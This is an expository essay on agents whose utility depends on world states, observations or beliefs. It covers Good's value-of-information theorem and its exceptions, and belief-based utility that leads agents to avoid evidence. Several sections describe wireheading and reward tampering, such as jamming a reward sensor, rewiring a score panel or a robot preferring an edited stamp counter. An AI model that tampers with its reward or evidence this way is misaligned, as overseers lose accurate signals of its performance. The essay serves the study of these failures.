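# Artificial agents that value comfortable beliefs over accurate ones

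## Three things an agent can value: the world, its observations, its beliefs

An artificial agent is a program or machine that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions based on the results it expects. A thermostat is a very crude example. Better ones are chess programs and the AI systems that browse the web, run code and carry out long projects without a person directing each step. People build agents to change something outside the agent, such as to warm a room, win a game or fix a bug. But the agent has only sensor readings and its own estimates to go on. Its designers may, deliberately or accidentally, make its measure of success depend on those readings or estimates rather than on the room, the game or the bug. Such an agent can sometimes raise its score by faking a reading, avoiding evidence or editing an estimate.

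One form of this is called wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines it as manipulating the mechanism that measures reward instead of pursuing the objective the reward is meant to encourage. The name goes back to experiments that Olds and Milner published in 1954, in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected food.

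For an artificial agent, a "comfortable" belief here means one that scores well by the agent's own measure, and the agent need not feel anything. If a program's score rises with its estimate of how many customers are satisfied, a high estimate is comfortable for that program, whether or not it is true.

### The loop between agent and world

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes the standard picture of an agent, which is a loop. The state of the world is how things actually are at a given moment, whether or not the agent can see it. The agent receives an observation, which is whatever reaches its sensors. The observation may show only part of the state, and may misreport it. The agent then takes an action, and the world moves to a new state that depends on the old state, the action and chance. The agent's history is the sequence of all its actions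 and observations so far.

Since the agent cannot see the state directly, it works with a belief: a probability for each state the world might be in, given the history. The belief changes in two steps each time round the loop. Write b(s′) for the probability that the agent gave to state s′ before it took action a, and T(s | s′, a) for its model of how likely that action is to turn s′ into s. The agent first predicts:

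predicted(s) = Σ T(s | s′, a) · b(s′), summed over all earlier states s′

When the agent receives an observation, it multiplies the predicted probability of each state by the probability that the state would have produced that observation, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This calculation is Bayes' rule, and revising beliefs this way is called Bayesian updating.

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome. The agent compares actions by their expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability under the agent's beliefs. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each history, and an ideal agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility. Saying that an agent "values" something means only that its utility depends on it. An agent's goals can be good while its beliefs are wrong, or the reverse.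 In Levine's example, a pizza drone has a perfectly friendly goal but sets the pizza down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the delivery address.

The usual defence of this picture is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. If an agent can compare any two lotteries, and its preferences have no cycles and satisfy conditions called continuity and independence, then some utility function exists whose expected value ranks the lotteries exactly as the agent does. The theorem doesn't specify what an outcome is. A complete record of what happened contains states, actions and observations, and a consistent agent could score any of them, so consistency alone does not make an agent care about the world.

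In reinforcement learning, the main method for training AI agents, a reward is a number that some evaluator sends to the agent. People often use the word as though it meant utility. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) splits each observation such an agent makes into the reward and everything else, and sets the utility of a history equal to the latest reward. Reward is then a kind of sensor reading, so an agent that maximises it values part of what it observes.

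### Three places for the score

A world-based utility function scores states of the world. An observation-based one scores what the agent observes, including any reward signal. A belief-based one scores the agent's beliefs, whatever the world is like.

Xu and Hubinger's *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* gives a similar but slightly different classification. It separates the agent from its environment and records the environment's state, the agent's internal state, its action and its observation at each time step. An agent's type depends on which of these four its utility function uses. The Stamp Collector values the state of the environment, because its utility is the number of stamps that exist. The virtual reality bot values its observations and aims for a perfect simulated environment for itself. Happiness bot values only its internal state, specifically being happy, and twitch bot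 values only its own action of twitching. Mixtures are common. A person who values both the state of the world and their own happiness has a utility function that uses two of the four.

Happiness bot only roughly represents an agent with belief-based utility, because an internal state can be anything inside the agent, such as a mood or a memory register, and a belief is one special case. Xu and Hubinger use that special case when they translate the standard model of agents into their own, taking the internal states to be the set of possible probability distributions over the world. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the similar term "belief-based rewards" for a different idea, a proposal of Hibbard's that is better called model-based utility. In that proposal, the agent uses its learned model to estimate how good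 the world is. The estimate is a means of scoring the world, whereas a belief-based utility function values the belief for its own sake.

Is there really such a thing as world-based utility? A commenter on *Locality of goals*, an earlier essay that presents Hubinger's classification, argued that there is not. The system can only ever check its inputs, its internals and its outputs, so a goal "about the environment" is shorthand for a goal about those. There is something to this. An agent that scores states by u(s) must average over the states it cannot distinguish, and its belief depends only on its history h, so the number it actually computes is

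U(h) = Σ P(s | h) · u(s), summed over all states s

which is a function of the history and nothing else.

But this objection is weaker than it seems, because the history contains the agent's actions as well as its observations, and the agent passes both through a model of the world before it assigns a score. An agent that remembers taping a photograph of stamps over its own camera will not conclude from the picture that it has more stamps. A score computed from the picture alone would ignore that memory. Hibbard likewise argues that utilities defined on a model of the environment have to depend on actions and observations together. A practical test is to offer a stamp-collecting robot a choice between one real stamp and an increase of ten in the memory cell where it stores its stamp count. A robot that ranks actions by how many stamps it predicts will exist takes the stamp, while one that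 ranks them by the predicted value of the memory cell takes the increase. Engineers could build either robot, even though neither would have direct access to stamps.

### When the difference shows

Most of the time, nobody could tell these agents apart. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes someone who wants an agent to put an apricot on a plate, watches the plate, and presses a reward button whenever an apricot is there. As long as the person presses the button only for real apricots, learning to get the reward is the same as learning to put apricots on plates. The two differ if the agent can seize the button, change what the button sends, take over the channel that carries the signal, or easily make fake apricots that fool the observer.

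Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, put this into symbols. An evaluator with utility function u looks at the state s and issues an inner reward u(s). The agent never receives that number directly. It receives an observed reward r, which is the inner reward after it has passed through a "delusion function" that belongs to the state. If the agent has left its sensors alone, the function changes nothing and r = u(s). If it has jammed its sensor at 1, the function returns 1 for every input. Now take two agents with the same beliefs P. One maximises observed reward and the other maximises the utility of the state:

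V_reward(a) = Σ P(s | a) · P(r | s) · r, summed over all s and r

V_world(a) = Σ P(s | a) · u(s), summed over all s

If none of the agent's actions can disturb the sensor, and the agent knows how the evaluator scores each state, then r equals u(s) with certainty. The sum over r reduces to u(s), so the two lines are the same formula and the two agents value every action equally. They disagree once an action can jam the sensor. In Everitt and Hutter's running example, a chess program gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An action that jams the sensor at 1 and loses the game is worth 1 to the reward maximiser and −1 to the other agent. Everitt and Hutter compare jamming the sensor to entering the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user the most pleasant delusions while making them useless to the real world. The reward maximiser would enter the machine, but the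 other agent would not.

A similar argument covers belief-based utility. Let f(b) be the score for holding belief b. If sensors always reveal the whole state and the agent updates by Bayes' rule, it always becomes certain of the true state, so f applies only to beliefs of the form "certainly s". If u(s) is defined as the score for being certain of s, a world-based agent with utility u makes the same choices. This equivalence fails as soon as the agent can falsify its sensors or rewrite its belief directly. It can also fail when the agent can choose not to look, because f may give a high score to uncertainty that looking would have removed.

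Xu and Hubinger observe that an agent with a utility function over observations will build itself a virtual reality but typically leave its own internals alone, while an agent that values internal states may build a virtual reality or alter its internals. They take this as a sign that "wireheading" is a confused concept, since both agents are maximising what they value, and it is hard to say whether an agent that values twitching is wireheading when it twitches. That seems right about the agents, but the word is still useful to designers because it names a particular gap between the score and the task. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* separates wireheading from the wider class of reward hacking, where the measurement works as intended but captures the objective poorly, on the grounds that the two need different remedies.

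Because the types act alike under ordinary conditions, behaviour is weak evidence of type. An agent that values its observations but has not discovered that it can fool its sensors acts just like one that values the world. Even a refusal to tamper doesn't show that an agent values the world. Xu and Hubinger imagine Alice, who turns down a perfect virtual reality. The simple explanation is that she values the outside world, but she might instead value observations and give a terrible score to the observation of entering the simulation. The second explanation is more contrived, but it fits everything she does. Behaviour does occasionally rule out a preference. If the whole environment is a single switch and an agent flips it at every step, no fixed preference for one position over the other explains that. (A reader of the essay pointed out that indifference would, so even this inference needs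 an extra assumption.) Xu and Hubinger therefore treat an agent's type as a fact about its internal mechanism, specifically what it represents and maximises.

The training method does not determine which of these an agent values either. Levine notes that an agent trained on a reward signal often does not adopt that signal as its utility, especially when it later works in conditions unlike those of its training. The formulas above define a reward maximiser exactly enough to prove things about it, but whether a given trained system resembles it is an empirical question.

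### The tank, the gauge and the panel

A small example has room for all three kinds of utility. A machine guards a tank, and the tank leaks with probability 0.4. The machine can patch the tank or leave it alone. A patch brings the same result whether or not there was a leak, and costs a little compared with the best case:

| State of the tank | Machine patches it | Machine leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
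| Sound (probability 0.6) | 8 | 10 |
| Leaking (probability 0.4) | 8 | 0 |

Before it acts, the machine can read a gauge that is always accurate, without penalty. After it acts, a panel displays the score from the table. The machine can rewire the panel to show 10 whatever happens. Rewiring doesn't affect the tank, but it disables the gauge, so a machine that rewires first has to choose, without a reading, between patching and leaving.

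The panel has that side effect because it is a small delusion box, a mechanism that lets an agent set its own observations, and such mechanisms often deprive the agent of information. Everitt and colleagues point out that when an agent and its reward function share sensors, the agent's need for information somewhat weakens its incentive to corrupt them. When the sensors are separate, that need no longer weakens the incentive.

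The state here is whether the tank is sound or leaking, together with what the machine has done to the tank and the panel. The observations are the gauge reading and the number on the panel. The machine's belief about the tank is the probability p that it leaks, which starts at 0.4 and goes to 0 or 1 if the machine reads the gauge. A machine with world-based utility scores the table entry for what actually happens, one with observation-based utility scores the number on the panel, and one with belief-based utility bases its score on p.

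## Why an agent that cares about the world wants free information

Without reading the gauge, the machine with world-based utility patches the tank, because patching brings 8 for certain, while leaving the tank alone brings 10 with probability 0.6, an expected value of 6. If it reads the gauge first, it can leave a sound tank alone and patch a leaking one, which raises the expected value to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do if it looks before it acts, which here is 9.2 − 8 = 1.2. The machine would lose the same amount if it first rewired the panel and disabled the gauge.

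The example is an instance of a general result, Good's theorem. An agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it acts. It expects to do better unless one action would be best whatever it observed.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in reply to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A horse may have one probability of winning given a little evidence and another given a lot. If both are correct given their evidence, why prefer to bet on the second? As Torsell recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), others had found the answer before Good. The philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version in an unpublished note, the logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and Savage proved the result in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954).

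### The proof

Write u(a, s) for the utility of taking action a in state s, P(s) for the agent's present belief, and P(o | s) for the probability that state s produces observation o. An agent that acts now must pick one action for all states:

V_now = max over a of Σ P(s) · u(a, s), summed over all s

In any given state, the probabilities of the possible observations add up to 1. Splitting each term according to what the agent would have observed therefore changes nothing:

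V_now = max over a of Σₒ Σₛ P(o | s) · P(s) · u(a, s)

An agent that looks first will pick the best action for its updated belief P(s | o). Before it looks, it doesn't know which observation it will get, so it averages over them:

V_look = Σₒ P(o) · [max over a of Σₛ P(s | o) · u(a, s)]

By Bayes' rule, P(o) · P(s | o) equals P(o | s) · P(s), which gives

V_look = Σₒ [max over a of Σₛ P(o | s) · P(s) · u(a, s)]

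Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out that the two formulas now differ only in the order of summing and maximising. For the tank, the inner sums are these:

| | Gauge shows "sound" | Gauge shows "leaking" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 4.8 | 3.2 | 8 |
| Leave alone | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Without looking, the machine can do no better than choose the row with the highest total, which is 8. If it looks first, it can choose the largest entry in each column, which gives 6 + 3.2 = 9.2. The column maxima always add up to at least the best row total, because the largest entry in each column is at least as large as that row's entry. The two totals are equal only if one row has the largest entry in every column, in which case looking could not have improved the machine's choice.

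Savage gives a shorter argument. The agent can ignore the observation, so it can still do anything it could have done without looking. In his example, a shopper decides whether to buy 0, 1, 2 or 3 pounds of grapes of unknown quality. Without more information, the best choice is one pound, with an expected utility of 1. A small test, such as tasting a few grapes, has five possible outcomes, and there are 4⁵ = 1,024 ways to assign one of the four quantities to each outcome. The best of these plans has an expected utility of about 1.26, and knowing the quality for certain would raise it to 2.

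Poor evidence can be worthless, but its expected value never falls below zero. If the tank's gauge were right only 80 per cent of the time, reading it would be worth 0.32. At 70 per cent, reading it would be worth nothing, because the machine would patch the tank whatever the gauge showed.

### The same result as a curve

A second proof uses the best expected utility the agent can achieve, seen as a function of its belief. If the machine thinks the tank leaks with probability p, patching is worth 8 and leaving is worth 10(1 − p), so the best it can do is

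V(p) = max(8, 10(1 − p))

The graph of V starts at 10, falls in a straight line to 8 at p = 0.2 and stays flat from there. It is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the graph never runs below the graph. Every such graph is convex because each action contributes a straight line and V equals the highest of these lines at each p.

Reading an accurate gauge moves p from 0.4 to either 0 or 1. The expected utility of reading it is the height, at p = 0.4, of the straight line joining the two ends of the graph, which is 9.2, compared with 8 on the graph itself. The 80 per cent gauge moves p only to about 0.14 or 0.73, so the line joining those two points on the graph lies much closer to it.

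This version needs only two assumptions: V is convex, and the average of the agent's possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, equals its present belief. The result then follows from Jensen's inequality. Skyrms gets the second assumption from what he calls condition M, which requires that, on the supposition that it will later give a claim probability x, the agent gives the claim probability x now. This means the agent treats the coming change of belief as learning. The change could come from thinking a problem through as well as from a sensor.

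Both proofs compare acting now with looking and then acting. They don't show that an agent should keep looking for as long as free information remains. Skyrms notes that if there were always more of it, an agent that did this would never act.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Looking must not change the state. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. If the tank's gauge worked by drilling through the wall, the tank would leak after every reading. The machine would then have to patch it and get the same 8 it could have had without looking.

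The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action given its new belief. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes, and a "compulsive loser" who updates correctly and then picks the worst option. Ulysses expected the Sirens' song to convince him that the rocks were harmless, so he was right to make sure that he wouldn't hear it or, failing that, couldn't act on it.

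Milder doubts can have the same effect. In an example from Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information*, Ann can watch one toss of a coin of unknown bias before she bets on the next. After one head, she ought to think another head has probability 2/3. A bet that wins or loses $1 is then worth a third of a dollar to her. But she suspects that she might overreact and take a bet that wins $2 or loses $10, which at those odds is worth −$2. If she thinks the probability that she will overreact is above 1/7, she does better not to watch. By the same reasoning, the machine should not read its gauge if it thinks it has more than about a 27 per cent chance of doing the opposite of what the reading supports.

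Even if Ann always updates perfectly, doubting that she will is enough to make her refuse free information. This doubt can be reasonable, because whether an agent will update correctly is an empirical matter. Neth adds that AI agents, and plausibly all agents with physical bodies, can also malfunction.

Finally, the agent's utility must not depend on whether it looks at the information. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who can read a plot summary first. The reader prefers the novel and would enjoy it whoever the villain turned out to be, but knowing the villain's name in advance would spoil it. Belief-based utility systematically breaks this condition because it scores the belief itself.

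Savage discusses a sick person who already has the best possible care and could find out whether the illness is fatal. This person could live fairly cheerfully with the fear of death but not with the certainty. Savage would count the psychological harm as a drawback of getting the information, so the information was never free. He admits that this can seem forced. It also risks leaving the theorem unable to rule out any refusal of information, since every refusal could be put down to a hidden drawback.

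### A peek into Newcomb's box

The proof assumes that the probability of each state doesn't depend on what the agent does. Evidential decision theory drops this assumption and rates an action by the expected utility conditional on taking it, so an action can score well because it is a sign of a good state. Causal decision theory counts only what the action brings about.

The usual case for separating the two is Newcomb's problem. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque one, and may take the opaque box alone or both. A good predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that the million is there, so an evidential agent leaves the $1,000 behind.

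Suppose the predictor offers a free peek into the opaque box, and her predictions are just as accurate for agents who get this offer. Once the agent has seen the contents, its choice gives it no further evidence about them, so it would take both boxes whatever it saw. But the predictor has probably left the opaque box empty for an agent that will take both. As Skyrms explains, the evidential agent therefore refuses to look. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, the agent values refusing and taking one box at $900,000, and peeking and taking both at $101,000.

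This agent cares only about money, and nothing in its utility function rewards ignorance. Whether it is wrong to refuse the information depends on which decision theory is right. A defender can say that agents who refuse tend to end up richer, and a critic can reply that looking can't remove the million, which is either there or not. Skyrms sides with the critic and argues that Good's theorem holds in causal decision theory, provided the information is really free and is only about the state.

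Schwarz disagrees and gives a counterexample. An agent has to take one of two boxes and has no evidence in favour of either. A psychologist has correctly predicted which box it would take without evidence, and has put a dollar in that box. Someone else offers the agent a note that names the box with the dollar, and the agent is 90 per cent confident that the note is right. If it doesn't read the note, it gets the dollar, because it will take the box the psychologist filled. If it reads the note, it will follow it and can expect 90 cents. The formula for V_now goes wrong here because it values each box separately at 50 cents and takes the maximum, although the agent can expect a dollar. The counterexample seems sound, but like the peek it needs a predictor whose forecast of the agent helped to set up the state. The tank leaks or doesn't leak regardless of what anyone predicted about the machine,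 so causal and evidential agents will both read the gauge.

### Agents that do not maximise expected utility

The independence condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns mixtures of lotteries. Suppose an agent prefers lottery B to lottery A. Then it should also prefer a gamble that gives B with some probability, and a third lottery C otherwise, to one that gives A with the same probability and C otherwise. The economist Maurice Allais devised choices in which many people violate this. In the version that Ahmed and Salow use in *Don't Look Now*, someone draws one of 100 tickets, and the prizes are in millions of dollars:

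| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gamble 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gamble 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Gamble 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, but prefer gamble 4, with its guaranteed million, to gamble 3. Suppose they can find out, before they choose, whether the ticket's number is above 11. If it is, both gambles in each pair pay the same. If it isn't, choosing between gambles 3 and 4 is the same as choosing between gambles 1 and 2, so they must rank both pairs the same way and reverse one of their current preferences. Someone who expects to go for the 5 million in that case can foresee that the information would lead them to take gamble 3 over gamble 4, and will prefer not to have it.

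Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, showed that any violation of independence leads an agent to decline free information in some choices. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, but prefers the mixture of A and C to the mixture of B and C. Before choosing between the mixtures, it can learn for free whether C has been ruled out. If it learns that C has been ruled out, it will choose B, so accepting the information amounts to choosing the mixture of B and C, which it likes less, and it declines. Given the other standard conditions on preferences, an agent that never declines free information must satisfy independence.

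Wakker offers this as an argument for independence, though he concedes that it may look circular. The argument assumes that receiving the information changes nothing else that matters to the agent, and a defender of independence could dismiss any counterexample by saying that it violates this assumption. Ahmed and Salow raise a different difficulty. Evidence can mislead, so people who think it rational to avoid risk may also think it rational to avoid some free evidence, and they need not accept Wakker's premise.

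### Ahmed and Salow's objection

Ahmed and Salow accept that Good's proof is valid but argue that its premises are open to dispute, so the theorem may be false. One disputed premise is independence. The other concerns what an observation is, and they challenge it with a case in which the agent does maximise expected utility.

An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in 60 directions numbered 0 to 59. A glance narrows its position to within one step either way. If the hand is at 53, the viewer learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the viewer becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even, when it is odd. Wherever the hand points, a glance makes the viewer two-thirds confident in the wrong answer. If a bet on "odd" and a bet on "even" each cost 60 cents and pay $1 for a win, a viewer who doesn't look will buy neither, while one who looks will always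 buy the losing bet.

Only a hand at 53 leaves exactly 52, 53 and 54 open, so a viewer who knew that this was the evidence could work out the hand's position. Ahmed and Salow argue that the viewer can't tell precisely what the evidence is. For all the viewer knows, the hand is at 54 and the evidence is "53 to 55". Good's proof assumes that the possible observations exclude one another, but "52 to 54" and "53 to 55" can both be true.

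They grant that the case depends on details. If a glance at 53 left the viewer 80 per cent confident of 53, looking would be worthwhile. The problem arises only when each neighbouring position keeps more than a quarter of the probability. The objection is also weaker against a machine with a digital sensor than against a human eye. The machine can store the reading and update on the exact fact that the sensor returned it, and such facts exclude one another. But a machine that updates only on "the hand is between 52 and 54", and ignores how the sensor produces its readings, will lose money just as the viewer does.

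Ahmed and Salow propose replacing Good's theorem with a rule they call Conditionality: a rational agent will make its action depend on the true answer to any question, whenever it can do so freely. Suppose the machine can install a relay between an accurate leak detector and the patching gear. The relay has four settings: always patch, never patch, patch if there is a leak, and patch if there isn't. Two of these are the machine's original options, so having the relay can't leave it worse off by its own standards. The proof requires only a consistent ranking of the options, and people with Allais's preferences can accept it too.

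Good's theorem follows from Conditionality if two more conditions hold. The observation must completely answer some question, which a glance at the clock doesn't do. And after hearing the answer, the agent must do what it would have set the relay to do, which people with Allais's preferences won't. The relay's best setting is worth 9.2, the same as reading the gauge, although the machine never finds out whether the tank leaks. An agent with world-based utility values knowledge only because it helps the agent choose an action that suits the state.

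### What a refusal reveals

Suppose engineers build a machine to look after the tank, and the machine doesn't read the gauge. If the reading was free and could have improved the machine's choice, at least one of the theorem's conditions has failed. The engineers can narrow down which one by changing how they offer the reading.

The engineers could first offer the machine the relay, connected to the same gauge. A machine that refuses this too may expect the measurement itself to do damage, or may not care about the tank. A machine that accepts the relay but still won't read the gauge wants its action to suit the tank's condition, and objects only to receiving the information. It may distrust its own updating, its preferences may violate the independence axiom, or its utility may depend on what it believes. The engineers could then offer the reading after the machine has acted, when it can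 no longer affect any decision. A machine that only distrusts its updating then has no reason to refuse, while one that assigns high utility to its own uncertainty still does.

A machine that refuses to read the gauge because it updates badly needs its inference repaired, while one that refuses because it values uncertainty needs a different utility function. If the machine has good evidence that it misreads gauges, it is right to refuse, and forcing it to look would make things worse until someone repairs the inference. Although refusal points to one of these faults, reading the gauge doesn't show that a machine cares about the world. A machine whose utility depends on the number on the panel will read the gauge just as readily, as long as it can't rewire the panel.

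## Utility that depends on beliefs, and when it leads to avoiding evidence

Belief-based utility breaks one of the conditions of Good's theorem, but it doesn't always make an agent avoid evidence. Some belief-based agents refuse free readings, while others would give up something for readings they can't act on. An agent can also strongly prefer one belief to another even when taking a reading doesn't change its comfort on average.

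Most of the theory comes from economists who wanted to explain human behaviour. Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?*, trace it to a model that George Akerlof and William Dickens published in 1982. Workers in that model choose an industry while they still see its dangers accurately. They know they will later come to think the work is safer than it is, and may then not invest in safety equipment. Akerlof and Dickens pointed out that people can reach a belief they like by persuading themselves of it or by choosing sources of information that are likely to support it. An agent that always updates by Bayes' rule can only try the second.

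In 2001 Andrew Caplin and John Leahy proposed a general framework called psychological expected utility. In their model, a person lives through two periods, and utility in the first depends partly on the probabilities the person gives to outcomes in the second. Anxiety and hope therefore count as outcomes themselves. *Health anxiety and patient behavior* (Kőszegi, 2003) uses the framework to explain why some people at high risk of cancer decline free test results. Economists have since extended the approach to beliefs about oneself, such as one's core traits and values. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) reviews this work.

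### A source of evidence is a lottery over later beliefs

Let b be the machine's probability that the tank is sound, which starts at 0.6. Reading the accurate gauge will move b to 1 with probability 0.6 and to 0 with probability 0.4. A machine that chooses to read is therefore choosing a lottery whose prizes are beliefs. If f(b) is the score for holding belief b, and bₒ is the belief the machine will hold after observation o, the comfort it can expect from a source of evidence is

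F(source) = Σ P(o) · f(bₒ), summed over all observations o

Not reading is a lottery with only one prize, the present belief, and brings f(b).

Bayesian updating restricts the lotteries on offer. The average of the later beliefs, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal the present belief. For any state s,

Σₒ P(o) · P(s | o) = Σₒ P(o | s) · P(s) = P(s) · Σₒ P(o | s) = P(s)

The first step is Bayes' rule, and the last holds because the values of P(o | s) add up to 1. For example, the 80 per cent gauge raises b to about 0.857 with probability 0.56 and lowers it to about 0.273 with probability 0.44, so the average is 0.6. A gauge rigged to favour good news gives the same average, as long as the machine's values of P(o | s) account for the rigging.

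So a Bayesian agent can't expect any source of evidence, however slanted, to make it more confident that the tank is sound. It can only choose how widely its later beliefs will spread around its present one, and the curvature of f determines whether it prefers a wide or narrow spread. If f is concave, bending downwards like a square root, Jensen's inequality gives F(source) ≤ f(b). A fall in b then reduces comfort more than an equal rise would increase it, so the agent does best without evidence. If f is convex, the inequality reverses, and the agent seeks evidence even when it has no use for it. If f is a straight line, the two sides are equal, and comfort gives the agent no reason to seek or avoid evidence.

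Eliaz and Spiegler compare avoiding evidence to turning down a gamble. The agent's current belief is like a person's wealth, and a source of evidence is like a fair bet. Someone whose utility is a concave function of wealth turns down fair bets, and an agent whose utility is a concave function of belief turns down evidence for the same reason.

Curvature can arise in unexpected ways. Caplin (2011), in *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory*, describes a person who may develop an incurable disease in ten years and believes with probability p that they won't. If they turn out to be healthy, their score is αp + (1 − α). If they turn out to be ill, it is βp, since it was better to have lived in hope. Both are straight lines in p. But a person with belief p also expects to be healthy with probability p, so their expected score is

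p · (αp + 1 − α) + (1 − p) · βp = (α − β)p² + (1 − α + β)p

This is convex if α is larger than β and concave if α is smaller. A more accurate test raises hope among people who will stay healthy and lowers it by an equal amount among those who will fall ill. Taking the test is worthwhile only if hope counts for more when the outcome is good than when it is bad.

### Adding comfort to the tank

Suppose the machine gets the usual score for the tank plus a comfort score of k√b, where k sets how much comfort counts. It receives the comfort score once, after deciding whether to read the gauge and before patching anything. This score doesn't depend on what it does to the tank afterward, so it still chooses between patching the tank and leaving it alone as before.

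If the machine reads the gauge, it expects 9.2 from the tank. It also gets comfort k with probability 0.6 and no comfort otherwise, for a total of 9.2 + 0.6k. If it doesn't read, it gets 8 from the tank and k√0.6 in comfort, or about 8 + 0.775k. The reading is worth 1.2 to its decision and costs about 0.175k in comfort, so the machine stays ignorant once k exceeds about 6.9. Other comfort functions give different results:

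| Comfort | Machine reads the gauge | Machine doesn't read it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| k√b | 9.2 + 0.6k | 8 + 0.775k | Refuses once k exceeds about 6.9 |
| kb | 9.2 + 0.6k | 8 + 0.6k | Always reads, and gains 1.2 |
| kb² | 9.2 + 0.6k | 8 + 0.36k | Always reads, and gains 1.2 + 0.24k |

All three machines get more comfort as they grow more confident that the tank is sound, but only the k√b machine ever avoids the gauge. If engineers connect the tank to the relay described earlier, which patches it whenever it leaks, the reading no longer helps with any decision. The k√b machine then avoids reading the gauge for any k above 0, the kb machine is indifferent, and the kb² machine still prefers to read it.

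A machine may also refuse an accurate gauge and accept a poor one. With comfort k√b and k = 10, gauges of different accuracy compare with not reading as follows:

| How often the gauge is right | Gain from a better decision | Loss of comfort | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 0.11 | −0.11 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.26 | +0.06 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.56 | +0.20 |
| 100% | 1.20 | 1.75 | −0.55 |

The machine does best with a gauge that is right about 90 per cent of the time. The square root is very steep near zero, so the last few per cent of accuracy, which would make the machine certain of a leak it already thought probable, reduce its comfort a lot.

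Kőszegi reaches a different conclusion about patients. In his model, a patient visits the best available doctor or none at all, and never chooses a bad doctor to limit what she learns. But his proof assumes that her aversion to information is the same at every level of expected health, and that the harm from a badly chosen treatment grows in proportion to the error. Neither assumption holds for the machine. *Emotional Decision-Makers and Anomalous Attitudes towards Information* (Barigozzi and Levaggi, 2008) instead lets the harm grow with the square of the error, and finds that patients prefer partial information when their aversion is mild but not negligible and a badly chosen action does little harm. Otherwise, they want either full information or none.

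### When fear outweighs treatment

Kőszegi's patient has no separate comfort term. Her utility is a function u of the health she expects, given what she knows and the best treatment she can choose with that knowledge. She refuses a free diagnosis if

u(expected health with a treatment chosen blind) > expected value of u(health with the right treatment)

If u is linear or convex, she always wants the diagnosis, because it improves her treatment. If u is concave, her choice depends on what is at stake. However frightened she is, she will find out if choosing a treatment without the diagnosis would leave her worse off on average than the worst diagnosis with proper treatment. She will also find out if every possible illness is fully curable, since no diagnosis would then be bad news. Anxiety doesn't make her neglect precautions that require no information, such as sunscreen.

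He also proves that a patient will almost never avoid a diagnosis when there is little uncertainty to resolve. Nearly any smooth curve looks like a straight line over a small range, so as the uncertainty shrinks, the fear of the news shrinks faster than the benefit of better treatment. As a result, anxiety keeps patients away from doctors mainly when the news could be very bad, which is often when a diagnosis would be most useful. The proof does not cover weak evidence about a large uncertainty, such as the 70 per cent gauge that the machine refuses.

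### Opposite wishes, identical choices

Eliaz and Spiegler show that agents with different favourite beliefs can still choose the same evidence. Suppose one machine has comfort k(2b − b²), which is highest when it is certain that the tank is sound, and another has comfort k(1 − b²), which is highest when it is certain that the tank leaks. Reading the gauge lowers the first machine's expected comfort from 0.84k to 0.6k and the second's from 0.64k to 0.4k. Both lose 0.24k, so both stop reading once k exceeds 5, and they would also make the same choice about any other gauge.

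The two comfort functions differ by k(2b − 1), which is a straight line. A straight line adds the same expected amount whatever evidence the agent chooses, because the average later belief is always the present belief. In general, with any number of states, an agent with utility u(b) ranks sources of evidence exactly as one with

v(b) = u(b) − Σ cᵢbᵢ, summed over all states i

where bᵢ is the probability of state i and the cᵢ are any fixed numbers. By choosing these numbers, one can reverse the agent's preference between being certain of one state and being certain of another without changing any of its choices between sources.

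Eliaz and Spiegler also identify familiar behaviour that the model can't produce. A patient might want more accurate tests when fairly sure of being healthy, and avoid them when fairly sure of being ill. A manager might consult advisers only when fairly sure of what they will say. Both people seem to be protecting a belief, but neither would behave this way if they updated by Bayes' rule and maximised the expected utility of their beliefs.

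The proof for the patient begins by subtracting a straight line from the utility function so that it equals 0 at both certainties. A fully accurate test is then worth 0 at every starting belief. Suppose a patient who is nearly sure of being healthy ranks this test above all others. For any uncertain belief x, if the patient starts close enough to certainty, some test would either confirm good health or lower the belief to x. The accurate test is at least as good, so the utility at x can't be above 0. Since this holds for every x, no test beats the accurate one at any starting belief, even for a patient who is nearly sure of being ill. The argument about the manager is similar.

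These results apply to agents that also care about the world, because the best total score an agent can reach is a function of its belief. For the machine with comfort k√b, that function is max(8, 10b) + k√b.

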